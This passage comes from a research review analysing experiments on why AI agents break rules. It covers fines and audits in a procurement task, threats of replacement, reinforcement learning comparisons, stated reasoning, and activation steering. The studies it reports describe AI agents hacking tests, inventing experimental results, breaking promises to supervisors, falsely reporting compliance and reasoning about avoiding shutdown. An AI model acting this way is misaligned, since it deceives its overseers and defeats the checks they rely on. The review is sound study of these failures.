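| Informational | 70% | 45% | 84% | 92% |
| Discretionary | 15% | 34% | 56% | 73% |

In the first two rows, adding a small fine reduced compliance, and larger fines restored it. The effect was clearest in Google's Gemini 3 Flash. Under the imperative wording, it complied in 100% of runs with no fine, 34% with the small fine, 86% with the medium fine and 100% with the large one.

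A rate based on 25 runs can easily be off by 15 or 20 percentage points, but chance can't plausibly explain a fall from 100% to 34%. The fall also recurred when the researchers changed the verb. Gemini's compliance dropped from 100% to 36% in the version where the regulation "mandates" certified suppliers, and from 100% to 24% in the version where the company "must use" them.

The effect is less general than Okamoto and colleagues suggest in their introduction, where they write that penalty information substantially reduced compliance in all the models. In their results for the imperative wording, five of the twelve models complied in every run, both with no fine and with the small one. Compliance fell sharply in Gemini and in Gemma 4 (from 100% to 48%), and less sharply in GLM 4.7 Flash (from 83% to 62%). With the informational wording, compliance fell in nine models.

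### Why a small fine should not reduce compliance

The cheapest certified supplier costs $2,400 more than the cheapest uncertified one, which charges $2,800. The prompts don't give numerical odds of an audit, but Okamoto and colleagues treat the three audit descriptions as chances of 20%, 50% and 80% in their analysis. The expected fines are then $480, $2,400 and $5,760, which bring the expected cost of the cheapest uncertified purchase to $3,280 with the small fine, $5,200 with the medium one and $8,560 with the large one.

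An agent that only minimised expected cost would therefore buy uncertified toner with no fine or a small one, be indifferent with a medium fine, and buy certified toner with a large one. Gemini's behaviour roughly fits this for the three stated fines. It does not fit when the prompt mentions no fine, because Gemini never bought uncertified toner in that case, even though doing so was cheapest.

An initial reluctance to break rules doesn't explain why Gemini committed violations with a small fine but none without one. In the log-odds formula, reluctance is the same at every level of the fine, so adding a small fine can only reduce violations or leave them unchanged. If we fit the formula to Gemini's results for the small and medium fines, it correctly predicts almost no violations with the large fine. But it also predicts a violation rate of about 78% with no fine, when the actual rate was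 zero. Something other than the expected fine must have changed when the researchers added the sentence about audits.

### Fines as prices

Economists had already seen people respond to a fine in this way. In *A Fine Is a Price* (2000), Gneezy and Rustichini studied daycare centres where a teacher had to stay after closing time when parents arrived late. The study covered ten private centres in Haifa, Israel, according to the Fines and Fees Justice Center's summary of the research, also titled *A Fine Is A Price*. Six centres introduced a fine for lateness and later withdrew it, while the other four served as a control group. According to a 1998 draft of the paper, late arrivals were recorded for four weeks before the fine was introduced, and the fine then lasted twelve weeks.

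The number of late parents rose significantly after the fine began, and it didn't fall when the fine ended. A follow-up, *The Second Day-Care Center Study* (Gneezy and Rustichini, 2005), notes that the original study had only weekly averages for each centre. These averages can't show whether more parents started arriving late or the same parents were late more often.

The best-known explanation is that the fine became a price. Once it was introduced, a late parent was buying extra care rather than imposing on a teacher. Metcalf, Satterthwaite and colleagues write in *Is a Fine Still a Price?* that the fine turned the care into a commodity. Okamoto and colleagues apply the same reasoning to language models, arguing that a stated penalty turns a prohibition into a cost-benefit calculation, in which the $2,400 saving outweighs a small penalty.

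Gneezy and Rustichini also suggested that a penalty can give people information. Parents may not have known what would happen if they kept arriving late, and they learned from the small fine that the consequences were mild. Similarly, an agent told only that the law "requires" certified suppliers might act as though a violation could have serious consequences. The small-fine prompt instead specifies an unlikely audit and a $2,400 bill. If so, the agent may be weighing penalties under both prompts, but assuming a larger one when none is stated.

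The agent could also infer from the sentence that the state doesn't care much about the rule. An agent that tries to follow the intent of its instructions might then give the rule less weight, without calculating any penalty.

#### Evidence for the rival readings

The discretionary wording helps to separate these explanations because it states that compliance is optional, which leaves little sense of obligation for a price to displace. Adding the small fine raised compliance in ten of the twelve models, though in some by only a few points. Compliance by OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B rose from 0% to 74%, even though an uncertified purchase was still $1,920 cheaper after counting the expected fine. The size of the fine can't explain this jump. More likely, the model treated the existence of a fine as evidence that the rule was binding after all.

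The fine may therefore make a strong rule look weaker and a weak rule look stronger, but this pattern doesn't hold for every model. When the regulation only "recommends" or "encourages" certified suppliers, a small fine raised compliance from 74% to 100% in Qwen 3.5 Flash but lowered it from 43% to 4% in Gemini. The idea that models treat the fine as a price fits Gemini better than Qwen.

The researchers also tested whether renaming the fine would make it seem more like a price. With the medium penalty, Gemini complied in 64% of runs when the prompt called it a "fine" and 28% when it called it a "charge". Okamoto and colleagues take this as support for the price reading. But the other words don't fit that pattern. Gemini complied in 60% of runs with "surcharge", which sounds at least as commercial as "charge", and in 48% with "penalty", which sounds at least as legal as "fine". The gap between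 "fine" and "charge" is weak evidence, because each word was tested in only 25 runs and this gap is the largest of several comparisons.

The prompts also differ in other ways. The researchers added the sentences about audits and fines to both wordings, but in the informational wording they also removed a sentence saying that the legal department wanted staff to be aware of the regulation. Removing this reminder might explain some of the fall from 70% to 45%. The imperative comparison avoids this problem, but its added text describes the fine as what happens "if we're caught", which may make the rule sound like something people try to get around.

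A useful additional condition would describe the random audits without giving their likelihood or the size of the fine. If compliance fell as much as it did with the small fine, that would be evidence against the view that the agent treats the fine as a price, because the agent would have no price to compare with the saving.

### Do the agents compare costs?

Compliance was generally higher with the large fine than with the small one, which suggests that the models respond to the size of the expected penalty. Another condition tested this more directly by adding a board policy to the prompt. Under this policy, the agent was to minimise procurement costs, include fines in the total cost, and not let fines override cost savings when the expected fine was below the extra cost of complying.

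This is close to an instruction to apply Becker's model. With the $7,200 fine, the certified supplier is cheaper overall if the chance of an audit is above one in three, and the prompt describes an audit as "likely", so an agent that followed the policy should have bought certified toner. Nine of the twelve models did so in fewer than half of their runs, and Gemini and Gemma never did. When the prompt had the same informational wording and fine but no board policy, those two had complied in about nine runs out of ten.

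The models therefore violated the regulation even when this cost the company more. They may have responded to the policy's emphasis on cost without working out which option was cheaper. Emphasis may also partly explain why they complied more when fines were larger in the main experiment, since a prompt with a large fine and a likely audit puts more emphasis on the regulation.

A note from a manager had a similar effect. In it, the manager authorised the agent to choose any supplier and promised to handle any compliance questions. With the large fine, Grok 4.1 Fast's compliance fell from 100% to 0%. The note gave the agent permission from someone with apparent authority, but it did not change the expected cost, because the company would still have to pay the fine.

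Repeating a price that an agent already knows can change its recommendation. In some conversations, the agent had seen all the prices and made a compliant recommendation, and an employee replied that the budget was tight and that certified suppliers cost nearly twice as much. With no fine, Nemotron 3 Super never kept its compliant recommendation after this reply, but always kept it when the employee only asked it to double-check. When the prompt mentioned a fine, it kept its recommendation after the complaint about cost in 20%, 64% and 85% of cases as the fine rose. The fine worked as deterrence theory predicts in these conversations, where the employee had drawn attention to the cost.

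### What changes along with the fine

The fine and the audit risk always rise together in the main experiment. From the small fine to the large one, the fine triples and the assumed chance of an audit quadruples, so the expected fine is twelve times larger. Because both change at once, the results can't show whether the models responded to the amount, the likelihood or both. Nor can they be used to test Becker's distinction between people who respond more to the chance of punishment and people who respond more to its size.

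The certified suppliers are worse in other ways. They have "decent" reviews and deliver in seven or eight days, while the uncertified ones have "good" reviews and deliver in two or three. The prompt asks for good quality and reasonable delivery times, so an agent that chooses an uncertified supplier may be trying to get the toner sooner.

The most important detail for the cost explanation is that supplier prices stay the same in every experiment, even in a test that replaced toner with safety equipment such as fire extinguishers. The study therefore measures how models respond to a sanction when the cost of complying is fixed.

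The models' reaction to the small fine shows that fines affect their behaviour in some way besides changing the expected cost. We therefore can't assume that a cheaper certified supplier would produce the same result as a larger fine. In the log-odds formula, the two would be equivalent, because only the difference between the expected fine and the price gap counts. Raising the expected fine by $1,000 has the same effect there as reducing the price gap by $1,000.

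The compliance rates also leave out runs in which the agent named no supplier. Okamoto and colleagues argue that these runs aren't compliant, so the published rates are upper bounds on compliance. But an agent that refers the purchase to the legal department hasn't broken the regulation either, so treating every non-compliant run as a violation would overstate how often it breaks the rule. Nemotron 3 Super named no supplier in 12.7% of its runs, more than any other model.

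#### The effect of a deadline

The study's largest effect came from an employee's message telling the agent that the order was urgent and that seven or eight days for delivery was "too long for this one". With the informational wording and the small fine, compliance fell to 9% or less in all twelve models. Okamoto and colleagues call this the "urgency exception" and describe it as a vulnerability that every model shares.

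The message adds time pressure, but it also rules out both certified suppliers by name as too slow, so the agent can't satisfy both the employee and the regulation. This makes the condition more like the impossible programming tasks than like a check that takes a few minutes longer. A better test of urgency would vary a certified supplier's delivery time between three, four and five days and measure how compliance changes.

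When the prompt told the agent to follow all laws "regardless of user request", some models complied despite the urgent message and the small fine. Qwen 3.5 complied in every run and GPT-OSS in 45%, while DeepSeek V3.2, MiniMax M2.7 and Gemma still never complied. The suppliers and delivery times were the same with and without the instruction, so the disadvantages of complying can't by themselves explain Qwen's behaviour.

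### Changing the apparent risk of detection

Some messages in the study suggested that audits were either more or less common than the prompt implied. In one, the employee mentioned that auditors had just fined the company's Austin office for a similar purchase. With the informational wording and the small fine, this message raised compliance from 8% to 92% in Grok and from 12% to 80% in Gemini.

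The message shows that audits happen, but it also gives the Austin fine as $4,800, even when the prompt has set the fine at $2,400, which doubles the apparent penalty. It also says the legal department wants staff to keep the case in mind. The message's effect therefore can't be attributed to detection risk alone.

A different message says that the Austin office bought from a certified supplier, passed an audit and pleased the legal department. This message also makes audits seem more likely, but doesn't mention a larger fine. Compliance rose to 60% for Grok and 28% for Gemini. The smaller increase could mean that the larger fine mattered in the first message, or that a story about punishment is more persuasive than one about a successful audit.

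A test in the opposite direction had an employee claim that audits in the area "basically never happen". Even when the prompt had not mentioned audits or fines, compliance fell from 96% to 60% in Llama 4 Maverick and from 71% to 25% in DeepSeek, though GPT-OSS was unaffected. The models that complied less may have been assuming that a violation carried some risk, since an agent that ignored unstated penalties would have no reason to care about missing audits. This supports the idea that a small stated fine can reduce the penalty an agent expects. But the employee's claim also implies that nobody takes the regulation seriously, so the result fits the other informational explanation too.

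### Threats for failure

A threat to replace an agent if it fails should encourage cheating only when honest work might fail. Suppose the filing agent will be replaced if it files fewer than five reports an hour. It can file five while doing every check, so the threat gives it no reason to skip any. If the target were ten, it could avoid replacement only by skipping checks. Threats should therefore have little effect on easy tasks and more effect on hard or impossible ones.

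The student project on sorting lists compared prompts that contained no threat, a threat to restrict the model's autonomy if it failed, or a threat to shut it down and replace it with another AI if it failed. For three of the four models, the number of hacks generally stayed the same or rose as the threat became more severe. GPT-5 mini hacked in every run where the task was impossible, so a threat could not increase its rate in those runs.

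These results are too sparse to show much. The models hacked only when the task was impossible, which leaves four relevant runs per model for each threat. Those four runs also differ in their time limits and in whether the prompt prohibited changing the tests.

Harsher threats may also have made the scenario less believable. With the original prompts, Claude Opus 4 wrote in 8 of its 24 runs that the situation might be a test, most often when the prompt threatened replacement. An agent that suspects a test may behave better because it thinks it is being watched, or worse because it thinks its actions have no real consequences.

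Roth and colleagues tested similar prompts in their text games, with 30 plays per model at each of three stress levels. They told the agent to win at the lowest level, promised a reward for winning and threatened punishment for losing at the middle level, and added at the highest level that another model would replace the agent if it lost or played too slowly. The effects were small, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro hacked less under greater stress.

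If the models were mainly trying to avoid the threatened outcome, they should have hacked more often, because reading the solution file makes a win more likely. The prompts also asked for a win in few turns, and looking through files didn't count as a turn, which gave the models another reason to cheat.

But the stressful prompts also threatened punishment for "mistakes". If a model counted cheating as a mistake, the prompt threatened punishment for cheating as well as for failing. That could explain why two models hacked less, though they may also have suspected that the prompt was a test. Each model played only 30 times at each level, so the experiment could have missed moderate effects in either direction. Using separate prompts to penalise losing, playing slowly and breaking the rules would show which penalty the models respond to.

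### Performance targets

Employers more often set targets than threaten to shut an agent down. Okamoto and colleagues recount an experiment by Scheurer, Balesni and Hobbhahn (2024), who ran GPT-4 as a simulated stock trader. Under pressure from a manager to perform better, the agent made an illegal trade using inside information and hid its reasons from the manager. Strong prohibitions in the prompt reduced the deception but didn't eliminate it. GPT-4 is now an old model, so the experiment is mainly useful as an early demonstration that a workplace target can lead an agent to break a rule it was given.

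*A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (2025) uses two versions of each scenario. In the mandated version, the agent receives a direct instruction to achieve a performance figure. In the incentivised version, the agent is under pressure to achieve the figure but chooses how to do so. The twelve models' violation rates ranged from 0.0% to 62.8%, and most were at least 25%.

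The two versions help to distinguish an agent that breaks a constraint because it was ordered to from one that does so on its own initiative. They don't show how much the target matters. In the filing case, a company could measure this by setting the target at four, six, eight and ten reports an hour while each check still takes ten minutes. An agent that does every check can file five reports an hour, so a sharp rise in skipped checks between four and six would suggest that the agent breaks the rule when it can't otherwise meet the target. If it skipped checks just as often with a target of four, the target would not explain the violations.

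## Comparisons between models with more and less reinforcement learning

Outsiders can't retrain a commercial agent, but they can compare released models that received different amounts of reinforcement learning. Suppose the inspection company tries two versions of its filing agent, one from before reinforcement learning and one from after, and the second skips more checks. Stronger optimisation may be the reason, but the extra training may also have made the agent more skilled, taught it a particular exploit, or changed its general tendency to break rules (b in the log-odds formula).

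### Four models before and after

Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues tested four pairs of models in their eight settings. In each pair, the second model was the first with further training, mainly reinforcement learning that rewarded correct answers to problems in areas such as maths and coding. The second model gamed its specification more often in all four pairs, with relative increases of 32% to 170%. For example, a rate of 10% would rise to 13.2% with the smallest increase and 27% with the largest.

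The smallest increase was in OLMo 3. Its developers had already fine-tuned the starting model on worked answers from QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1, two models trained with reinforcement learning, so the starting model isn't a clean baseline and may have learned some of their behaviour. The next smallest increase was 56%, from DeepSeek-V3 to DeepSeek-R1.

Gaming rose by an average of 301% in the three coding settings and 43% in the other five. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues point out that much of the training used coding problems. The models may have been rewarded for similar exploits, or they may have learned a style of reasoning that makes gaming more likely even if they never gamed a training problem. The researchers can't tell which without access to the training runs.

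Greater skill probably explains part of the difference, since a weak model often can't complete the exploits in the coding settings. Khalifa and colleagues saw a related effect when they tested their trained models on new programming problems. The models hacked less on the more difficult set, which the researchers attribute to the hacks being harder to carry out.

The smaller increase outside coding is therefore better evidence that training changed the models' inclinations. In one multiple-choice setting, the prompt identifies the wrong answer that will score highest, so gaming the score takes almost no skill.

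Comparing a model before and after reinforcement learning can't show whether the training reward was at fault. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues cite a statement by Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, that Claude 3.7 Sonnet writes code for specific test cases partly because training had rewarded this. In that case, optimisation strengthened the habit, but only because the reward allowed it. The same amount of training with a better reward might not have strengthened it.

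### Thinking longer

Many models have a setting for how much they reason before they answer. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues compared low and high settings in six models (2,480 and 16,000 tokens of reasoning for the Claude models and Gemini 2.5 Pro). All six gamed more at the high setting, but the error bars overlapped for three, and every model gamed less in at least one of the eight tasks. In the sales task, more reasoning reduced gaming by the Claude models and increased it in o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The Claude models also gamed at least as often with no reasoning as at the high setting.

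Training makes lasting changes to a model's weights by reinforcing whatever scored well, while longer thinking leaves the weights unchanged. Thinking for longer gives the model more opportunity to find an exploit and work out how to use it, but also to notice that the exploit is against the user's wishes. It adds optimisation pressure only if the model spends the extra tokens searching for a higher score, which could explain why the effect is weak and varies between tasks.

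*LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (Helff, Delfosse and colleagues, 2026) found a stronger effect in logic puzzles. The model reads descriptions of several trains and must write a general rule that picks out the eastbound ones, such as "a train is eastbound if it carries a red car". A simple checker also accepts a list of the eastbound trains, which isn't a rule. To detect such lists, the researchers renamed the trains and checked the answer again, since only a real rule still works after the renaming.

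In 1,000 puzzles, GPT-5 mini never used this shortcut at low effort, but used it 32 times at medium effort and more than 80 times at high effort. The share of the hardest puzzles that it solved with a real rule also rose, from 8% at low effort to 44% at high effort. The extra thinking therefore helped the model find both real rules and shortcuts that pass the checker, and there is no sign that it made the model prefer the shortcut.

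### Two DeepSeek siblings

Thaman compared DeepSeek-V3 with DeepSeek-R1-Zero. Both started from the same base model, which had only learned to predict text. DeepSeek trained V3 mainly through supervised fine-tuning and R1-Zero through reinforcement learning alone. On identical tasks, V3 used an exploit in 0.6% of runs (95% confidence interval 0.1–2.6%) and R1-Zero in 13.9% (10.0–18.5%), so chance is unlikely to explain the gap. The gap appeared in all four kinds of work.

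Thaman nevertheless calls the comparison observational, because the two models share a base model but differ in all their later training. R1-Zero was trained with reinforcement learning, but it also lacks the fine-tuning that V3 received. If the fine-tuning examples taught V3 to do tasks in the expected way, R1-Zero might cheat more often than V3 even without any effect from reinforcement learning.

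Comparing R1-Zero with DeepSeek-R1 suggests that training other than reinforcement learning matters. R1, which was trained with both reinforcement learning and supervised fine-tuning, gamed Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues' settings 56% more often than V3 did. In Thaman's tasks, R1-Zero's exploit rate was 23 times V3's. But the two studies used different tasks, and V3's rate in Thaman's was 0.6%, which left far more room for a large multiple.

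Thaman finds the same pattern among models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. For example, GPT-4o used exploits in 0.9% of runs and the reasoning model o3 in 11.8%. However, the comparison groups models by whether reinforcement learning dominates their later training or is one part of a broader programme that includes safety. It therefore can't separate the effect of more reinforcement learning from that of less safety training.

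Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 3.7 Sonnet and Sonnet 4.5, in order of release, had exploit rates of 0.6%, 3.9% and 0.0%. The amount of reinforcement learning in each isn't public. If Anthropic added safety training or repaired flawed training tasks before Sonnet 4.5, we would expect the rate to fall whether or not the amount of reinforcement learning changed.

General skill doesn't explain the differences either. Claude Opus 4.5 completed the largest share of tasks of any model, 88.5%, and had an exploit rate of zero.

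### Reinforcement learning and harder work

Thaman also tested both siblings on the hard variants of the tasks, where honest work takes about twice as many tool calls. This gives a rough crossed design that varies both the amount of reinforcement learning and the difficulty of honest work. No published test of finished models comes much closer to crossing these two factors.

The odds in this table are this report's own calculation from Thaman's rates. Odds are the chance that a run includes an exploit divided by the chance that it doesn't.

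| | DeepSeek-V3 | R1-Zero |
|---|---|---|
| Standard tasks | 0.6% | 13.9% |
| Hard tasks | 3.9% | 22.3% |
| Rise in percentage points | 3.3 | 8.4 |
| Odds, standard | 0.6/99.4 = 0.0060 | 13.9/86.1 = 0.161 |
| Odds, hard | 3.9/96.1 = 0.0406 | 22.3/77.7 = 0.287 |
| Hard odds divided by standard odds | 6.7 | 1.8 |

The harder work changes R1-Zero's behaviour more than V3's when the change is measured in percentage points, but less when it is measured in odds. A reader could therefore use the same four numbers to argue that reinforcement learning either increased or reduced the model's cost-sensitivity.

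The log-odds formula favours the second reading. It predicts that the log-odds of exploiting rise more steeply with cost in a more heavily trained agent, but here they rise by 1.9 for V3 and only 0.6 for R1-Zero. If the rates are accurate, R1-Zero's training raised its exploit rate at both levels of difficulty without making it more responsive to difficulty.

The conclusion is similar after allowing for the extra opportunities to cheat on longer tasks. If R1-Zero had the same chance of cheating at every tool call, the longer tasks alone would raise its rate from 13.9% to about 25%, which is more than the measured 22.3%. By this count, harder work doesn't make R1-Zero more likely to cheat at each call. For V3, the extra calls would produce a rate of only 1.1%, well below the measured 3.9%.

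#### How far to trust the ratio

V3's ratio depends on very few exploits. Thaman's design gives about 275 scored runs per model, so a rate of 0.6% means roughly two exploits. With one exploit, the ratio would be about 11, and with three it would be about 3.7. If V3's true rate on standard tasks were 2.6%, the top of its confidence interval, the ratio would be 1.5, below R1-Zero's. Thaman gives no interval for either model's rate on hard tasks. V3 also has non-zero rates in all four kinds of work, which would require at least four exploits, not two.

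The high ratio probably isn't a fluke of V3's runs, because the other models show a similar pattern. By the same calculation, the odds rise by a factor of 4.6 to 5.8 in the three other models that start below 1% but above zero, and by a factor of about 2 in the models that start above 3%.

Even so, the pattern may come from the additional decoy files in the hard variants rather than from effort. If these led every model to open something it shouldn't in an extra three runs out of a hundred, a rate of 0.6% would become 3.6%, six times as high, while a rate of 13.9% would become 16.9%, an increase of about a fifth. The kinds of exploit that Thaman recorded fit this explanation, since V3 mostly used information that wasn't meant for it, whereas R1-Zero mostly skipped required steps or tampered with the evaluation. Rerunning the hard tasks without the additional decoys would test this explanation.

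### Successive checkpoints of one run

A checkpoint is a copy of a model that developers save during training. Comparing checkpoints from one run avoids many of the differences between separately trained models, although the model's skill and the chance that it has found an exploit still change between checkpoints.

Helff and colleagues tested two versions of OLMo with 32 billion parameters. OLMo 3.1 had the same training set-up as OLMo 3 but longer reinforcement learning. In 1,000 train puzzles, OLMo 3 never listed the trains instead of giving a rule. OLMo 3.1 did so 13 times, with 2, 1, 3 and 7 cases in the four quarters of the puzzles from easiest to hardest. OLMo 3.1 solved no more of the harder puzzles than OLMo 3 and fewer of the easiest (81% against 99%), so greater skill at the puzzles can't explain the change.

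This is another small comparison that varies both optimisation and difficulty, but it can't show how they interact. OLMo 3 scored zero at every difficulty level, so we can't tell whether it responded to difficulty differently from OLMo 3.1. The extra training may have made the model respond to difficulty, or it may have raised the scores just enough to make an existing pattern visible.

Helff and colleagues conclude that the shortcut is specific to models trained with reinforcement learning on automatically checked answers. None of the models they classify as trained without it used the shortcut. But this kind of training isn't sufficient, because OLMo 3 at both sizes and GPT-5 mini at low effort had it and didn't use the shortcut either. In their own training runs, shortcuts spread when the reward came from the checker that accepts lists, but not when it came from the checker that renames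 the trains.

#### What two checkpoints can miss

*Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR* (Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson, 2026) tested 16 checkpoints of the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 3 model. It measured how often the model's written answers to 76 scenarios included ideas such as avoiding shutdown, gaining resources or deceiving its overseers, which is different from measuring specification gaming. The rate was 25.0% after supervised fine-tuning, 46.1% at step 200 of reinforcement learning, and 11.8% at the end.

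The rate of the behaviour nearly doubled by step 200 but had fallen to half its starting level by the last checkpoint, so the apparent effect of training depends on which checkpoints are compared. The exact peak is uncertain, because a single scenario changes the rate by 1.3 percentage points and the two language models that judged the answers agreed in only 55% of cases at the peak checkpoint. But the rate stayed above 30% from the start of reinforcement learning to step 600 and was well below that from step 800 onwards, so the rise and fall don't depend on a single checkpoint.

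Much of the rise came before reinforcement learning began. After supervised fine-tuning, the developers trained the model on pairs of better and worse answers, and the rate rose from 25.0% to 38.2%. This stage also separates the two OLMo models that Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues compared, so reinforcement learning may not have caused all of the 32% increase in gaming between them.

That pair used the larger, 32-billion-parameter OLMo 3, which Alparslan and colleagues also tested before and after the same stretch of training. The rate of bad answers about shutdown, resources and deception fell from 35.5% to 22.4%. The training thus seems to have increased one kind of bad behaviour and reduced another, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that more optimisation makes a model worse in general.

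#### Beliefs about what the grader rewards

In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) tested whether OpenAI's o3 increasingly acted on its beliefs about its grader, the program that scores its answers, during reinforcement learning. The researchers, from OpenAI and the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, used four checkpoints from a run that included no safety training. Outsiders don't have access to these checkpoints.

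To change the models' beliefs, the researchers fine-tuned copies of each checkpoint on invented documents such as memos and news articles. The honesty test used an early and a late checkpoint. One set of documents described a grader that rewards finishing the task at all costs and company leaders who demand honesty. Another set described a grader that rewards honesty and leaders who demand finishing the task at all costs. The model then had to promise a supervisor not to use a file-editing tool that it needed to complete a programming task.

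| Belief about the grader | Early checkpoint broke its promise | Late checkpoint broke its promise |
|---|---|---|
| Rewards finishing the task | 40% | 87% |
| Rewards honesty | 24% | 9% |

The gap between the two beliefs grew from 16 to 78 percentage points, and the odds ratio, by this report's calculation, grew from about 2 to about 68. The late checkpoint reacted more on both scales, which wasn't true of R1-Zero.

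The late checkpoint also broke its promise less often than the early one when it believed that the grader rewarded honesty. This fits the log-odds formula, which predicts that a larger β produces more violations where violating scores higher and fewer where honesty does. The match is only partial, because the formula describes training on an actual score, and these copies earned no reward for acting on their new beliefs. The late checkpoint seems to have learned a more general habit of doing what it thinks the grader rewards.

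Later checkpoints might instead have absorbed the documents better. Højmark and colleagues examined this and several other explanations and found none adequate. In experiments with harmless coding choices, such as single or double quotation marks, the model increasingly followed the grader's preference over those of other authorities. Its choices changed little in conflicts that didn't involve the grader, such as those between users and company leaders. The trend towards the grader was clear in two of the four main coding tests and mixed in the other two.

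The documents may also have affected honesty directly. Fine-tuning on either set lowered the early checkpoint's rate of broken promises well below its original level, perhaps because the documents drew attention to keeping promises. The differences in rates between the two beliefs are therefore more informative than the individual rates.

Højmark and colleagues varied the reward that the model expected, which corresponds to g or s in the filing model, but kept the work the same. To test whether sensitivity to the extra work of complying grows in the same way during training, researchers could repeat the promise task at each checkpoint with an alternative to the forbidden tool that takes five, ten or twenty extra steps.

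## Stated reasons, internal activations and incident reports

Many agents write out their reasoning before they act, but this text may not reveal why they broke a rule. Suppose the filing agent writes that the check takes ten minutes and then skips it. It might have skipped the check because it was slow. But training might instead have made skipping a habit, in which case the agent would have skipped a quick check too, and the remark about time might only have been a plausible thing to write.

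### What agents write when they break rules

In Thaman's benchmark of tasks with optional shortcuts, models with visible reasoning gave an explicit rationale for 72% of their exploits. In the published examples, they often mention efficiency. One agent found a folder of metadata beside its logs and reasoned that checking it first would be "much more efficient" than scanning the logs. Another wanted to change the settings of a speed test because this was "simpler and more reliable than rewriting the algorithm".

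Another agent decided to invent the results of a machine-learning experiment, "given time constraints". Every run had a 15-minute limit, but Thaman describes the prompts as containing only the problem, the file locations and the required outputs. The agent may therefore not have been told about the limit.

The 72% figure also covers only runs with an exploit. Agents may mention saving effort just as often when they do the work honestly. If so, these remarks wouldn't help explain the exploits.

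In the toner study, 96% of violations mentioned the regulation, but this figure depends on the conversation. The "reasoning" here is the agent's message to the employee, which a judge model classified. In the main experiment, between 7% and 27% of each model's violations didn't mention the rule. When an employee pressed the agent to choose an uncertified supplier, and the prompt had no added instruction to obey the law, at most 5% of each model's violations left it out. Some of those employees brought up the regulation themselves, which may be why the agents mentioned it. Over all conditions, the share of violations that didn't mention the rule ranged from 1.6% for Llama 4 Maverick to 7.4% for Mistral Small. *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?* found that this share was not related to how often a model broke the rule.

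The student project on sorting lists counted how often the agents admitted in their notes that they were passing the tests dishonestly. Gemini 2.5 Pro did so in 90% of its hacks, Claude Opus 4 in 80%, GPT-5 mini in 58% and Llama 4 Maverick in none, though Llama hacked only twice. In many of the other hacks, the agent described the impossible time limit as a bug and "fixed" it. GPT-5 mini sometimes argued that storing the answers in advance didn't break any rule. The notes can't show whether the agents had misunderstood the rule or were making excuses.

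Stated reasoning is more useful for ruling out ignorance. *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026) examined 467 episodes in which agents cheated on programming tasks whose tests contradicted the specification. In 97% of them, two judge models agreed that the agent had recognised the contradiction, and in 34% the agent called its own approach a hack, hardcoding or cheating. Most of these agents evidently knew they were departing from the specification, whatever the cause.

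An agent's final report is less reliable. *Unfinished-Bench* (2026) examined violations that occurred only when the agent worked persistently. Gemma 4 26B falsely reported compliance after 12 of 20 such violations, and Qwen 3.8 27B after none of 10. The models with the most violations also tended to disclose them least often, so an auditor who relied on final reports would miss the largest share of violations in those models.

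### Why a stated reason may not be the cause

One way to test a stated reason is to change the thing it mentions and see whether the behaviour changes too. *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* includes such a test, in which some prompts contained a cue about an auditor. Among the episodes in which DeepSeek cheated, the share where it considered detection rose from 18% without the cue to 53% with it, and for Qwen it rose from 17% to 62%. Neither model cheated less with the cue, although someone who read only the reasoning might think that the risk of detection had strongly influenced the decision.

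The same could be true of remarks about cost. A model learns from text in which people justify shortcuts by saying they save time, so it can give this reason whether or not a quicker honest route would have changed its choice. Reasoning can also leave out a real influence, so an agent that never mentions cost may still be sensitive to it. Thaman cites work by Anthropic showing that models may not mention hints they relied on, and 28% of the exploits in the benchmark had no stated rationale.

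Even an accurate reason may not distinguish between the three explanations. A filing agent rewarded in training for reports per hour and one that learned from clerks who skipped slow checks could both truthfully write that they skipped a check because it takes too long. The auditor would know that the delay influenced the agent, but not whether optimisation had made the agent sensitive to it.

### A signal of repeated failure

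Researchers can also examine a model's *activations*, the numbers it computes as it processes text. They can treat the activations at one layer as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions, where some concepts correspond roughly to directions. Fischl-Lanzoni and colleagues looked for a direction that represents a task going badly and tested whether it affects cheating.

The researchers had three models write short stories about 50 tasks, such as tuning a neglected piano or finding a software bug. In some stories the work advanced, and in others attempts failed and old problems came back. The instructions prohibited emotional language and any statement of how the task was going, and none of the stories involved cheating. The researchers averaged a model's activations over each kind of story and subtracted the going-well average from the going-badly average. They then removed patterns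 that also occur in neutral conversations and called the result the *task badness* direction. A model's task badness at any moment is how far its activations lie along this direction, as a percentage of their overall size.

To check what the direction measures, they showed the models a failed test followed by a sentence saying how many times the fix had failed and how many seconds the test had taken. Task badness rose with the number of failures until about ten, then levelled off. It didn't rise comparably with the number of seconds, so the direction isn't just responding to larger numbers. The stories probably explain the difference, since those about tasks going badly describe failed attempts and recurring problems, and a slow test is neither. But the seconds referred to a single test, so the result doesn't show how a model responds to hours of accumulated work.

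The clearest results come from Qwen3.6-27B on an *ImpossibleBench* task with contradictory tests. In runs where the model cheated, task badness rose from about 3.8% to 6.1% over the ten turns before it first edited a test. In the other runs, it rose by only 0.2 points over the same period. After the model cheated, task badness fell to 0.8%, close to its level on a solvable version of the task. Runs that kept failing without cheating ended at 5.6%.

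The rise makes cheating more likely but doesn't determine it. If we pick one cheating run and one honest run at random, the cheating run has the larger rise about 77% of the time. No fixed level triggers cheating, since 73% of the honest runs at some point reached the level at which other runs cheated.

#### Changing the signal

A rise in the signal before cheating doesn't prove that the signal causes the cheating, since it might only reflect failures that lead the model to cheat for some other reason. The researchers therefore used *steering*, which meant adding the direction to Qwen's activations or subtracting it while the model worked. They measured the strength of the steering as a fraction of the activations' overall size, and used one task on which Qwen nearly always cheated and another on which it cheated less than half the time.

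| Dose | Cheating on the first task | Cheating on the second task |
|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 0% | – |
| −0.375 | 10% | – |
| −0.25 | 39% | – |
| −0.125 | 83% | – |
| 0 | 97% | 41% |
| +0.125 | – | 75% |
| +0.25 | – | 87% |

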